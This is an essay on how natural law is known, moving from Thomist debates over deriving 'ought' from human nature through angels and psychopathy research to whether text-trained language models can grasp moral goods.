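1. Human children cannot feed or protect themselves for years, and they learn to speak and to live with others only from the people around them.
2. A child tends by nature to grow into a mature human being.
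3. Whatever a living thing needs to reach the maturity toward which it tends is good for it.
4. Care is therefore good for children.
5. Human parents tend by nature to raise their offspring, so a child's growing up is one of the parents' own ends.
6. People ought to do what their natural ends require.
7. Parents therefore ought to care for their children.

The fifth premise is necessary because the child's needs show only that somebody should look after it. "Ought" first appears in the sixth, although "good" appears in the third.

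Pakaluk denies that anything illicit happens at the sixth premise. He starts from what Aquinas calls necessity of end, the sense in which food is necessary for life and a horse for a journey. A plant needs water to grow, and we can equally say that it must or ought to have water. Pakaluk thinks these expressions state the same fact with different emphases. It is likewise a fact that a mother needs to see that her child grows, if the child's well-being is one of her ends. He suspects that people object to the step because they hear "ought" as a command, and no command follows from a description.

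Long finds the norm earlier, in the tendencies that the second and fifth premises describe. In his view, nature is never "in neutral gear", so a complete description of human beings already includes what they ought to seek. Murphy is more cautious. He thinks Hume's rule against deriving "ought" from "is" shows at most that the natural law theorist needs "bridge truths" to connect claims about human nature with claims about human goods. The third and sixth premises are bridge truths.

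Grisez and Finnis could accept the first four premises as true statements about children. They would object to the sixth if it is supposed to follow from facts alone. If its "ought" means only that the end requires something, it gives no direction to a parent who does not see the point of that end. If the "ought" does direct the parent, it depends on a practical insight that the child's life and growth are worth pursuing, and the earlier premises do not supply that insight.

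The two sides would therefore differ over a father who feels nothing for his baby. On the derivation account, the child's growth is one of his ends whether he cares about it or not. He might accept this as a description of fathers and ask why he should act on it. Pakaluk offers a kind of answer by imagining a plant that becomes rational and says that plants do not need water. The plant is wrong, and it is also at odds with itself, because it tends by nature to grow. A father who denies his duty would be at odds with himself in the same way.

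This plausibly describes what is wrong with the father, but a person can go against one natural tendency for the sake of another, as people do when they fast. To give the father a reason, the argument would have to show that he should not override this tendency, and the seven steps do not show that.

The third premise raises a further problem, because people disagree about what completes a human being. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Jensen tries to settle the purpose of sexuality almost by examining the physiology of the sex organs. He cites the English Dominican Columba Ryan, who replied to such arguments that a person is not simply a complex of organs and that human fulfilment depends on communication with others. Jensen and Ryan would both accept the third premise but draw different conclusions from it.

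### Murphy's objection and the working grasp of human nature

Very few parents have ever gone through an argument like this one. Murphy points out that natural law theorists hold that everyone knows the basic principles, but that the arguments needed to derive them are beyond many people. In an earlier version of his article, which Matchulat quotes, he wrote that a consistent natural law theorist "could hardly hold" that derivation is the only way to know the human good. In the 2025 revision he calls this view only "a strain" to hold, and refers readers to defences by Jensen and Stephen Brock.

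The usual reply is that ordinary people already have a working grasp of human nature. Pakaluk says that Aquinas was making ordinary thought more precise, and that most people know human nature the way they can tell quantity from quality. The philosopher J. Budziszewski similarly holds that the natural moral law is one of the easiest things in the world to know, though its theory is one of the hardest to get right.

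A farmer who has raised both calves and children knows that a calf soon stands and that a child needs years of being carried, fed and talked to. He would never state the second premise, but if his daughter stopped growing he would think something had gone wrong. This answers the complaint that only philosophers can know such things.

But the farmer learned this largely by looking after children. It is hard to say whether he first knew what a child is and then concluded that care is good for it, or learned both together. If he learned both together, derivation does not explain how he came to know what he knows, though it may still be a good way to justify it, which is the role Matchulat gives derivation.

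Murphy thinks people can know the goods both by inclination and by derivation from human nature. He suggests that practical experience could supply the bridge truths that a derivation needs. The study of human nature could correct a list of goods based on inclination alone, which might otherwise have to include power and prestige.

### Life forms and human flourishing

Long's and Jensen's derivations presuppose a God who orders human nature to its ends. Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson, whom Murphy lists as nontheistic writers in the natural law tradition, connect a thing's good to its nature without making God the lawgiver. In *Natural Goodness*, as quoted by Matchulat, Foot says that goodness in living things depends on "the relation of an individual to the 'life form' of its species". A life form is the characteristic way members of a species live, grow and reproduce.

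Thompson examined the kind of sentence that describes a life form, such as "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying." The sentence is true even though most mayflies die before they breed, so it is not a statistical claim. It describes how a mayfly's life goes when nothing interferes, and anyone who knows this can tell when a particular mayfly has fallen short of that pattern. "Human parents raise their children" is the same kind of sentence. If Foot and Thompson are right, it could replace the second and fifth premises above, and a neglectful parent would be defective as a human being.

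People also compete for power in every society we know of, though. Aquinas could say that God gives human nature only sound inclinations, but a philosopher who does without God needs another way to decide which patterns belong to human flourishing. Asla and Paladino (2024), in *From Ethical Naturalism to Aquinas' Notion of Natural Law*, give that task to reason. They set aside the question of God for the moment and define a "humble" moral naturalism, in which biology and psychology have a significant role in shaping ethics. They think Aquinas could accept this, since he treats natural inclinations as necessary but not sufficient for morality. For instance, reason has to give the sexual inclination a specifically human form.

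Asla and Paladino also argue that a morality entirely out of line with our biology would fail to motivate us and would threaten the survival of the species. This limits what a human morality could be but still allows many different ones. Their naturalism is modest enough that Grisez could probably accept it, so it does not settle his disagreement with McInerny.

### Whether an outsider can understand a life form

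Pakaluk thinks an observer could understand human beings without being one, much as botanists understand how oaks live without being oaks. Natural law, he writes, could be worked out by "a god surveying the human race", who understood what kind of creature a human being is and framed laws by which such creatures could reach their ends together. Aquinas's account of how we discover natures seems to allow this, because an observer can follow its steps without sharing the nature being studied. As Matchulat explains, we first learn a thing's activities and what they aim at, then infer its powers and inclinations, and so come to understand its nature.

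Yet Matchulat also says that we must grasp an organism's good "from the perspective of that very life form", and he credits Foot and Thompson with a similar view. An oak has no point of view, so for an oak this can only mean judging it by the standards of oaks, which a botanist can do. For human beings it may mean more, because many human activities are hard to recognise without knowing what people see in them. An observer could learn from growth records that babies need milk. But to recognise that a father pulling faces at his baby is playing with it, the observer would also need the idea of play, which people normally get by playing. Perhaps the observer could get it in some other way, but the farmer's working grasp of human nature does not show how, because the farmer was once a child himself.

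Even Long gives inner experience some part, remarking in a footnote that knowing one's own thirst "plays a role" in understanding that water is good for one. Asla and Paladino go further and deny that there can be any absolute grasp of the good independent of all inclination. But they are writing about practical reason, which belongs to someone with ends of his own to pursue. An observer can know that water is good for an oak because the oak tends to grow, whatever the observer's own inclinations.

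Pakaluk does not think the first-person point of view gives people any advantage in discovering what natural law is. He thinks the only thing unique to that point of view is the practical contradiction of denying a precept of one's own nature. The god in his example could know that human parents ought to care for their children. If the god denied this, he would be mistaken, but he would not be contradicting himself in practice, as a human parent would.

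## Angels and people with little moral feeling as test cases

Aquinas believed in real observers much like the god who surveys the human race in Pakaluk's thought experiment. Angels, in his view, are intellects without bodies who know human beings and watch over them. They never get hungry, have no children and feel no passions. People with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose typical signs include a lack of empathy and guilt, have human bodies and appetites but little of the feeling that usually accompanies moral judgement. Most people have a body, appetites, moral feelings and a human nature all at once, so ordinary cases do not show which of these moral knowledge requires.

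### How angels know human beings

According to Aquinas, human beings have to learn through the senses. Therese Cory (2018), in *Embodied vs. Non-Embodied Modes of Knowing in Aquinas*, explains the process using an apple. Its colour, texture and smell affect a person's sense organs and produce a likeness of that particular apple, called a phantasm, in the imagination. The intellect then gets a universal likeness, or "intelligible species", from the phantasm, and through it the person understands what an apple is.

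An angel cannot learn in this way, because he has no sense organs and a material thing cannot act directly on an immaterial mind. Aquinas concludes in question 55 of the *Summa* that God gives angels the likenesses of things together with their angelic nature. The things did not cause the likenesses, but the two match because God made both. He calls these likenesses "connatural" to the angels. The word here describes how an angel comes to have his knowledge, not an affinity like the chaste man's with chastity.

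In question 57, *Angelic Knowledge of Material Things*, Aquinas argues that angels also know individual people, because they guard them and nobody can guard what he does not know. He rejects the opinion that angels know particular things only through their general causes, as an astronomer can calculate an eclipse, because the astronomer does not know that the eclipse is happening now unless he sees it. He concludes that the likenesses God gives angels must include both what makes each thing the kind of thing it is and what makes it this particular thing.

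Many scholars take angelic knowledge to be a more skilful version of ours. Cory rejects this reading, which she compares to a master silversmith and an apprentice making the same vase. On her interpretation, embodied and bodiless knowing are different kinds of act, roughly as seeing and hearing are. She asks whether a bodiless mind at the first performance of Beethoven's Ninth would have heard music as the audience did, heard it in some other way, or heard nothing. Aquinas thinks it unreasonable that people should know by any of their powers something that an angel does not know by his intellect. If Cory is right, an angel may know everything we know about pain or sweetness without knowing it the way we do.

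Aquinas therefore does not think that knowledge of human beings requires a human body. But his angels have this knowledge only because God gives it to them. A bodiless mind that had to learn for itself would be worse off than a person, since on Aquinas's principles physical things such as apples and human beings could not act on it. Aquinas says that human souls have to seek their understanding through bodies, and that otherwise God would have joined them to bodies for no purpose.

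### Why an intellect must have a will

In question 59, *The will of the angels*, Aquinas argues that angels must have wills. All things come from God's will, so each is inclined toward good in its own way. Beings with intellects understand goodness itself, and not only the particular good things that the senses perceive, so they are inclined toward good in general. This inclination is the will, and angels have it because they have intellects.

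In a second argument in Question 60, Aquinas says that a thing's nature comes before its intellect, and that whatever belongs to nature as such must remain in natures that also have an intellect. Every nature has some inclination, and in an intellectual nature this is a natural inclination of the will, which Aquinas also calls natural love.

For Aquinas, every intellect has some inclination, because a knower who tended toward nothing would not have a nature. We can still ask what a knower with inclinations unlike ours would understand of natural law.

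The argument from God's will persuades only those who accept that everything comes from a good creator. Others may find it easy to imagine a mind that recognises what is good for each thing and wants none of it. The argument from nature requires less, because a mind that did not tend even toward understanding would hardly be thinking. But a tendency toward truth is much less than a will inclined to good in general, and the argument needs a further step to get from one to the other.

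Aquinas holds that an angel has a will but no emotions, because passions such as desire and fear belong to the sensory appetite, which needs a body. When he speaks of love or joy in an angel, he means a simple act of will, such as wishing someone well. He treats the "fury" of demons as a metaphor. An angel also chooses without deliberating, because he sees the truth at once. The angel is still free, since he understands goodness in general and can judge whether a particular thing is good. A sheep also judges that a wolf is harmful, but by contrast, nature has fixed that judgement for it.

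### The angel's good and the human good

Aquinas says that an angel naturally loves himself, other angels and God. The angel loves himself because everything naturally seeks its own good, and he loves other angels because they share his nature. He loves God more than himself because a part naturally puts the whole before itself, as a hand goes up without deliberation to protect the body from a blow.

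In that last article Aquinas applies natural law to angels. He says that the duty to love God above oneself is a moral precept, that all moral precepts come from the law of nature, and that the angel therefore loves God in this way by natural love. This argument comes in the short passage before his own answer, which reasons from parts and wholes without mentioning law, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. Still, the argument fits his definition of natural law as the share that rational creatures have in the eternal law, since that definition does not mention bodies.

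Angels share some of the inclinations by which Aquinas orders the precepts of natural law for humans. They tend toward their own good and toward God, but they have no inclination to mate or raise offspring. An angel who guards a child knows that its parents ought to feed it, and on Aquinas's account he knows this better than they do. But he does not know it as a precept for himself, since he is not a parent and does not eat. A person who knows the human good thereby knows their own good, which is not true of an angel.

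An angel's natural love also does not make him especially attached to people. Aquinas says that natural affection rests on a shared nature, and that an angel loves others less the less he has in common with them. An angel would therefore naturally love human beings less than he loves other angels. If he cares for a particular child, he probably does so by choice and in obedience to God.

Angels fit neither of Aquinas's two ways of judging about chastity, which are by having the virtue and by having studied moral science. They cannot have the virtue as human beings do, because they have no bodily desires for it to govern. Aquinas does ascribe temperance to angels, but only in the sense that they moderate their will to conform to God's. They have not studied moral science either, since they do not reason from principles to conclusions. They must judge human chastity by understanding what human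 beings are, which is closer to the student's way than to the chaste person's.

Angels also raise a problem for Finnis if his requirements apply to every knower. Finnis thinks a person must have felt the urge to question before he can see that knowledge is good. An angel has never wondered about anything he can know by nature, yet Aquinas would hardly say that an angel fails to see that knowledge is good. Finnis can reply that he is describing how human beings learn. If so, his requirements concern what people must have experienced to grasp a good, and leave open what other minds would need.

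Natural inclinations do not make anyone good, as Aquinas's account of the demons illustrates. He says the fallen angels keep a natural affection for the good angels, whose nature they share, but also hate them for their righteousness. Their natural love is sound because God put it there, but their choices are wicked.

### Blair's study of moral and conventional rules

Psychologists have asked whether people with psychopathy know right from wrong but do not care, or fail to grasp the difference. Much of the dispute started from a 1995 study by James Blair. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* (2022), Blair tested psychiatric hospital patients legally classed as having Psychopathic Disorder.

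Blair borrowed his test from research on children. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy 2013) explains that the researcher names something people ought not to do and asks whether it would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three agree that talking in class, which breaks a conventional rule, is fine if the teacher permits it, but say that pulling hair, which breaks a moral rule, is wrong whatever the teacher says.

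Blair's psychopathic participants did not reliably draw this distinction, and he attributed this to a lack of empathy. In *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, he argues that a child learns from the victim's distress that hitting is bad, because the distress is unpleasant to the child and so works as a punishment. A child who does not mind the distress would learn that hitting is against the rules, but not why it differs from talking in class.

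The participants' mistake was surprising, though, because they tended to say that no breach of any rule was acceptable, even if an authority allowed it. If they had thought that all rules were mere conventions, they should have said that hitting was acceptable whenever an authority allowed it. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed so that they would be released sooner. Levy notes that their answers could equally mean that they regarded every rule as moral. The sample was small, and later attempts to repeat the result supported it only in part. Levy reports that in one of them, young people who scored high on psychopathy could tell moral from conventional offences, but did not reliably do so by judging whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it.

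### Later tests of moral judgement

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, tried to remove the incentive to look reformed. They told 109 prison inmates that half the offences on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, so the inmates could not call everything wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the inmates sorted the list. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

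Levy thinks the new format changed the question, because an inmate who knows that half the items count as moral wrongs can work out which ones most people would choose without consulting his own opinion. An anthropologist can do the same for a society whose morality he does not share. Intelligence accounted for 54 per cent of the differences in performance, which fits this explanation, though clever people do better on most tests. The study found that psychopathy as a whole had no measurable effect on the task, but the part of the psychopathy score that measures emotional deficits did predict worse performance, which leaves some room for an effect of blunted feeling.

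*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies covering 4,376 people. Some studies asked people whether they would harm one person to save several, and others asked them to rank reasons for a decision, such as self-interest or universal principles. The average correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. For the ranking tasks alone it was 0.10, which could have been due to chance. In the unpublished studies it was 0.03, so the true figure may be lower than the average.

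Individual studies also varied widely around the average, with correlations from -0.41 to 0.67. *Rational, emotional, or both* (2021) found that the four components of psychopathy were related in contrasting ways to people's answers in dilemmas, so their effects can cancel out in a total score. Willingness to sacrifice one person to save several is also a doubtful sign of defective moral knowledge, because many philosophers defend it.

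Marshall and her colleagues separately analysed a questionnaire about which concerns matter to people when they judge right and wrong. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (-0.26) and fairness (-0.17), but only slightly less to group loyalty (-0.07). The results measure how much weight people give a concern, and someone may know that an act is harmful but give that little weight.

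Other experiments suggest that psychopathy may affect moral judgements about particular kinds of harm. When Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 criminal psychopaths with 25 other offenders, the groups differed only over accidental harms, which the psychopaths judged more permissible. Since nobody intends an accident, a person who condemns one is probably responding to what happened to the victim. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening people but had little effect on judgements about injuring them. If that is right, many earlier studies found little impairment because they asked about injuries.

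### Missing knowledge or missing motivation

Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students, for each of ten moral dilemmas, whether a certain act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. We would expect this if they knew what was wrong but cared less about it. However, the participants were students answering questions about imaginary cases, and few of them are likely to have been psychopaths in the clinical sense.

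Levy proposes a third possibility, that psychopathic people know what the rules are but do not believe them. Knowledge requires belief, and a person can predict which acts others will call wrong without thinking them wrong himself. Levy's argument does not rely on psychopathic people's failure to act morally. He predicts that, if asked the right questions when they had nothing to gain by appearing good, they would deny that some moral rules bind them.

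Tassy's results are some evidence against Levy's view, unless the students took "acceptable" to mean acceptable to most people. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment that tested the two meanings separately. Some American participants said whether they themselves found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy is associated with different personal standards and also with a somewhat different understanding of what society condemns.

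The evidence as a whole suggests that people with psychopathy probably know what morality forbids. They probably differ from other people more in how much they care about it than in what they know, though they may judge less well when the wrongness of an act depends on someone's distress. It is harder to establish whether they believe the rules they can recite, since researchers have to rely on what they report.

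### What the theories of natural law would predict

None of these researchers set out to test a theory of natural law, so any predictions have to be inferred from the theories' claims about people in general. The experiments cannot test Aquinas's own claim about inclinations, because people need not feel them. Someone without guilt or pity has the same natural inclinations as everyone else.

Maritain's view is more vulnerable to the evidence, because he thinks the intellect consults tendencies that a person experiences in himself. Someone who feels little concern for others should have little to consult about harming them, so he should judge soundly about his own survival and poorly about cruelty. The small correlations count against this prediction, although the results on fear fit it better.

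Maritain could reply that the essential inclinations survive in psychopathic people in a warped form. He could also say that such people learned the rules from parents and teachers, and so do not know them as natural law. But then no experiment that only has people judge which acts are wrong could count against his view.

Grisez would expect a narrower gap. Psychopathic people get hungry, ask questions and enjoy doing things well, so they have the data that reason needs to grasp the goods of life, knowledge and skilled performance. It is more doubtful that they can grasp the good of friendship, if people learn its value as Grisez did, by minding someone else's sadness. The questionnaire results only partly support this, because psychopathy had the least effect on loyalty, the concern that seems closest to friendship.

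Grisez can also accept that someone knows the basic goods and still acts badly. A contract killer may understand quite well what he is taking from his victim.

On the derivation account, intelligence and ordinary experience should be enough to learn what is good for human beings, so people with psychopathy should know roughly what others know and differ in whether they act on it. Most of the evidence fits this account. Their difficulty with fear can also fit, because psychopathy makes people less sensitive to others' fear, and someone who does not notice that a person is frightened lacks a fact to reason from. Haldane could explain the same result differently. If emotional response is itself a way of recognising that something is bad, a person who does not respond lacks that way of knowing, even if he notices the fear. The experiments do not decide between these explanations.

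All the participants also grew up among people with ordinary feelings, and learned words such as "cruel" and "unfair" from them. Their answers show how much of morality a person with little moral feeling can learn from such an upbringing, but not whether he, or a whole society of people like him, could have discovered it without one.

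## What a machine can learn from human moral writing

The people in the psychopathy studies learned words such as "cruel" from others, but they also had hunger and pain of their own. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts with only the words. Its developers collect an enormous body of text, from novels and law reports to arguments on internet forums. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "they buried him beside his", a well-trained model makes "wife" likely and "invoice" very unlikely. During training, a program adjusts the weights to make the word the author actually wrote slightly more probable. After trillions of words the model predicts well, which it could not do without learning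 a great deal about what people praise, condemn and mourn. Many recent models also learn from images. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and people's ratings, which gives it stable tendencies of its own.

A widow writes a letter about her husband's funeral because she loved him and grieves for him. When a model is trained on the letter, its weights change slightly. Training therefore exposes the model to what human inclinations have produced, but not to the inclinations themselves.

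### A dead body and the refuse

Anscombe thinks casual sex dishonours the body. In a passage that Haldane quotes, she compares perceiving this dishonour with knowing that nobody should leave a corpse out "for the collectors of refuse to pick up". She calls such knowledge mystical, though "as common as humanity". Haldane treats it as a case of recognising something as good or bad through a felt response.

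People rarely state the rule that a dead body may not be put out with the rubbish, because hardly anyone needs to be told. But many writers take it for granted. Sophocles' Antigone defies a king to bury her brother, and newspapers treat an undertaker's mishandling of bodies as a scandal. A model trained on such writing will give the rule when asked. It can also discuss cases that few people have written about, such as what a hospital should do with an amputated leg. Theories of natural law differ on what kind of knowledge, if any, the model has when these answers are right.

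Human moral writing reports judgements that people's inclinations produced. On Maritain's account, a machine without those inclinations has only the reports, so it must take its starting points on trust. Some of the knowledge might never be written down, because Maritain says knowledge by inclination is "perhaps incapable of giving account of itself, or of being translated into words".

The example suggests that this loss is smaller than it sounds. People who cannot explain why they wash and dress a corpse still do it, and other people describe them doing it. Maritain thought that moral knowledge appeared in social patterns before it appeared in personal judgements, and writing records those patterns in great detail. Writing also records warped patterns, such as propaganda that describes the enemy dead as vermin. A reader with sound inclinations can judge the propaganda against them, whereas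 the machine can only compare it with other texts.

Grisez and Finnis would not count respect for the dead as a basic good. They would have to connect it with one, perhaps friendship or religion, since a dead man has no life left to protect but his family and friends are still attached to him. The machine would then need to grasp that friendship is good. On their theory, people grasp this through insight into their experience, as Grisez did when he noticed his father's sadness. A language model has been trained on thousands of stories like his but has never minded anyone's sadness, so it would need to have the insight without the experience.

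Blind pupils can learn geometry without seeing a drawing, because raised figures or a careful description can give them everything they need. Grisez's story probably cannot replace his experience in the same way, because readers understand it partly through having disappointed a parent themselves. So on this theory, the machine probably has the true sentence "friendship is good" without seeing the point of friendship.

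The derivation account leaves more room for a machine to have this knowledge. Aquinas counts burying the dead among the works of mercy. He says burial serves the dead man by preserving his place in people's memory and by respecting the fondness he had for his body while he was alive, though it does nothing for the corpse as such, which cannot feel. A reasoner could start from the facts that people remember one another and are fond of their own bodies, and conclude that throwing a body out with the rubbish wrongs the person whose body it was. The reasoner doesn't need to be fond of a body to follow this argument, so in principle a machine could follow it, as Pakaluk's god could.

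In practice it is hard to know whether a machine has derived a moral conclusion from premises about human beings. A vet can examine a cat, but a model trained on text has only what people have written about themselves and each other, so its premises are testimony. The same texts also contain the conclusion, which the model may be repeating. A better test would be to describe an invented species whose bodies dissolve at death and whose families treasure the nests of their dead, and to ask the model how members of the species should treat a nest. A sensible answer would be some evidence that the model had derived it, and there is no obvious reason why a capable model would fail to give one.

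On Matchulat's account, inclinations direct people's attention to human goods. This suggests that authors have already noticed those goods by the time a model trains on their work. They write far more about funerals than about worn-out furniture, and in describing a death they mention who sat with the dying man and who arrived too late. A model that learns to predict such details is relying on what the authors noticed.

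Matchulat's account may leave the most room for a machine to know natural law, because it requires only that a belief come from a reliable source. If people can pass on reliable beliefs by testimony, a machine might acquire them that way too. But the divine guarantee covers only natural inclinations. People have also written at length about money and revenge, and the machine learns from the greed and anger in that writing along with everything else.

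### Knowing colours by testimony

Maritain grants that a moral philosopher may lack virtue "and yet know everything about virtues". Such a philosopher answers a question about courage by consulting his concepts, and has what Maritain calls a merely intellectual conformity with the truth. A language model looks like an extreme case. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff credits language models with "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations", because a person can read only so many books.

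But Maritain's philosopher is human. Even if he is a coward, he has been afraid, and he knows from experience what courage has to overcome. The machine is more like someone who knows colours only from other people's descriptions.

People blind from birth or infancy can know a great deal about light and colour. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight as an infant, taught Newton's optics at Cambridge in the early eighteenth century. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) mentions studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colours much as sighted people do. A blind person can know that orange is closer to red than to blue, and that ripe tomatoes are red, but he cannot tell the colour of an unfamiliar shirt without asking somebody.

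Mooney and Nowacki make a similar point about smell in *Aquinas on Connaturality and Education*. Humans can smell, but dogs are by nature better suited to it and so know scents that we do not. A police officer learns where a trail leads from the dog's behaviour, and would lose the trail without the dog.

The comparison with colour is misleading here, because a description of an act can include who did it, to whom and for what reason, and a reader can usually judge from these whether it was wrong. If morality were like colour, which nobody can work out from a description that leaves it out, a machine could repeat general truths but would need human help with every new case. When an undertaker has left bodies piled in a yard, a machine that processes the newspaper report has much the same information as the newspaper's readers.

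Haldane mentions the view that a thing is red if and only if it would look red to a normal observer in normal conditions. If an act were likewise wrong only because it would horrify normal observers, a being without horror would always have to rely on other people's reactions to know that it was wrong. Thomists hold that wrongness depends on human nature and its goods, so they can allow other ways of discovering it, much as Saunderson could work out how a prism bends light. The comparison with colour fits best for the feeling of horror, since a blind man does not know what red looks like and a machine without feeling would not know what it is like to find a body among the bins. Whether it would also miss a moral truth depends on whether horror is itself a way of knowing, as Haldane thinks, or only leads people to notice something they could have learned otherwise.

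The machine is also worse off than a blind person in another way. Blind people can safely rely on the sighted because sighted witnesses nearly always agree. Moral witnesses agree that the dead are not rubbish, but they disagree about abortion, war and property, and someone who has only their word cannot check for himself who is right.

### What models recover without bodies

Xu and colleagues measured how much of human concepts language can convey. They used about 4,442 words and two existing collections of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. In these collections, people had rated how good or bad a word's meaning was, how exciting it was, and how far they experienced what the word refers to through each of six senses and through movements of five parts of the body. The researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, running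 each model four times.

On most qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, the models' ratings correlated with people's at above 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For how good or bad a word's meaning is, GPT-3.5 reached 0.90. Agreement was weaker for the senses and weakest for movement. The researchers also tested whether a model agreed with a person as well as one person agrees with another. They found no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the qualities not tied to the body, but in only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six of those on the senses and movement were GPT-4's.

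One of the six senses in the study was interoception, the sensing of inner bodily states such as hunger. It is probably the closest of these measures to the inclinations Maritain has in mind. GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini fell 1.8 to 4.1 standard deviations short of human agreement on it, while GPT-4 fell only 0.11 short. GPT-4 has no body either, so lacking one does not by itself explain the other models' shortfall. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, and its gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on qualities connected with sight, but the two models also differed in other ways that the researchers could not examine.

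The models were best at recovering whether people regard something as good or bad, which is evidence against the view that moral meaning is the part language loses. They were worst at recovering movement, and few precepts depend on knowing how it feels to move. But rating a word is much easier than judging an act, and a model could learn that people rate "betrayal" as bad without being able to recognise a betrayal.

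Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with a task that comes closer to measuring attention. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for the properties, situations or associations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and mere word association. Compared with people, the models gave many more word associations and far fewer emotions and inner states. They also checked whether the same words drew the same kinds of answer from models and people. The best model had an average correlation of 0.37 with people, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97, and larger models did not reliably do better.

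The people in this experiment answered in German and the models worked from English translations, which may have widened the gap. But a second experiment with 236 other abstract words gave almost the same result, 0.33 against 0.91.

The models did much better when the researchers asked them directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities, including emotion and morality. The best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. In Google's Gemma models, the researchers also found internal features that tracked some of these qualities, and strengthening a feature could make the model produce more answers of the matching kind. So the information was present in the models, but without direct questions they did not use it as people do.

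This experiment bears on the idea of borrowed attention. When asked, the models could report which matters touch people's feelings, but they seldom raised those matters unasked. The experiment used only lists of words, and a model may well attend to grief in a conversation about a funeral. Still, the results suggest that models learn what people attend to more easily than they learn the habit of attending to it.

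### Advice that people prefer

People rate models' moral advice highly. In the first study in Dillion, Mondal and colleagues' *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, 501 American adults compared moral explanations from GPT-3.5 with explanations by other participants. They thought the model's were more morally correct and more trustworthy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In the next comparison, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert's advice in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist".

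Researchers at the Wharton business school also used the column, which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes. Penn Today reports that experienced professionals who did not know the source could not tell whether ChatGPT's advice was more or less useful than Appiah's, and that randomly chosen participants preferred the AI's advice 59.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers studied people's reluctance to take such advice, 72 per cent of one group said they would not prefer an AI's answer, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Among those who read answers without knowing the source, only 46 per cent did not prefer the AI's. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found something similar with everyday dilemmas. People rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but the models persuaded them just as well.

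This is roughly what Aquinas's two ways of judging would lead us to expect, since a student of morals can correctly say what chastity requires without being chaste. But the studies measured readers' opinions of the advice, and people can like a fluent, sympathetic answer that is wrong. Most of Appiah's readers are also poor judges of whether he has noticed a difficulty they would have missed.

In *A moral Turing test (2026)*, thirty people and two older versions of GPT-3.5 answered a set of moral dilemmas and explained their choices. Another 153 participants guessed whether a person or a machine had written each answer. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time.

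The models in that experiment also reproduced a well-known oddity of human judgement. People are less willing to save several lives by pushing a man off a footbridge than by a less personal method, and the models' answers shifted in the same way. Psychologists often explain the human pattern by an emotional reaction to pushing someone. A text-trained model has no such reaction, so it presumably learned the pattern from the writing of people who do. The dilemmas came from a published study, and the models may have trained on discussions of those cases.

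### Prudence and the particular case

Aquinas thinks that a person can master a science or a craft without being good, but cannot have prudence without moral virtue. He explains why in question 58 of the part of the *Summa* on human action. Someone deciding what to do needs sound general principles, which he can get by natural understanding or by study. He also needs the right end to look good to him in his situation, and passion can prevent this. A man may know that adultery is wrong and still, under desire, see this particular affair as good. Moral virtue corrects this by making it connatural to him, in a way, to judge rightly about the end. In another passage that Haldane quotes, Aquinas compares this with taste, which judges flavours according to its own condition.

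Suppose an epidemic has filled a town's mortuary, and the only vehicle left for moving the dead is a refuse lorry. Anyone who knows Anscombe's rule will see the objection to using the lorry. But if the bodies would otherwise lie in the street, a prudent official might have it washed, cover the dead and let a relative ride with the driver. Nobody can tell from a book whether this is decent treatment or only a way for the official to spare himself trouble. A lazy official and a conscientious one could give the same reasons for the same decision, and Aquinas would say that only the conscientious one can be relied on to judge whether it is decent.

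A machine with no ends of its own might advise the lazy official correctly, but on Aquinas's account it would have only part of prudence. Aquinas holds that passions need a body, so a machine would have no desire or laziness to mislead it, and in that respect it may be better placed than the official. But moral virtue also makes a person want the right end, and prudence has to command the act as well as judge what it should be.

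Its advice may not be steady either. The preprint of Cheung, Maier and Lieder's *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) describes a first study that compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models chose more altruistically than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a moral rule conflicted with a calculation of costs and benefits, the models leaned toward doing nothing even more strongly than people did.

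A second study with 490 people found the same leaning, and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever the question. If a doctor asked such a model whether she should continue a treatment, and then whether she should stop it, it might answer "no" both times and so recommend opposite things. PsyPost reports that people showed no such tendency, and that the biases appeared across different models, ways of asking and types of dilemma.

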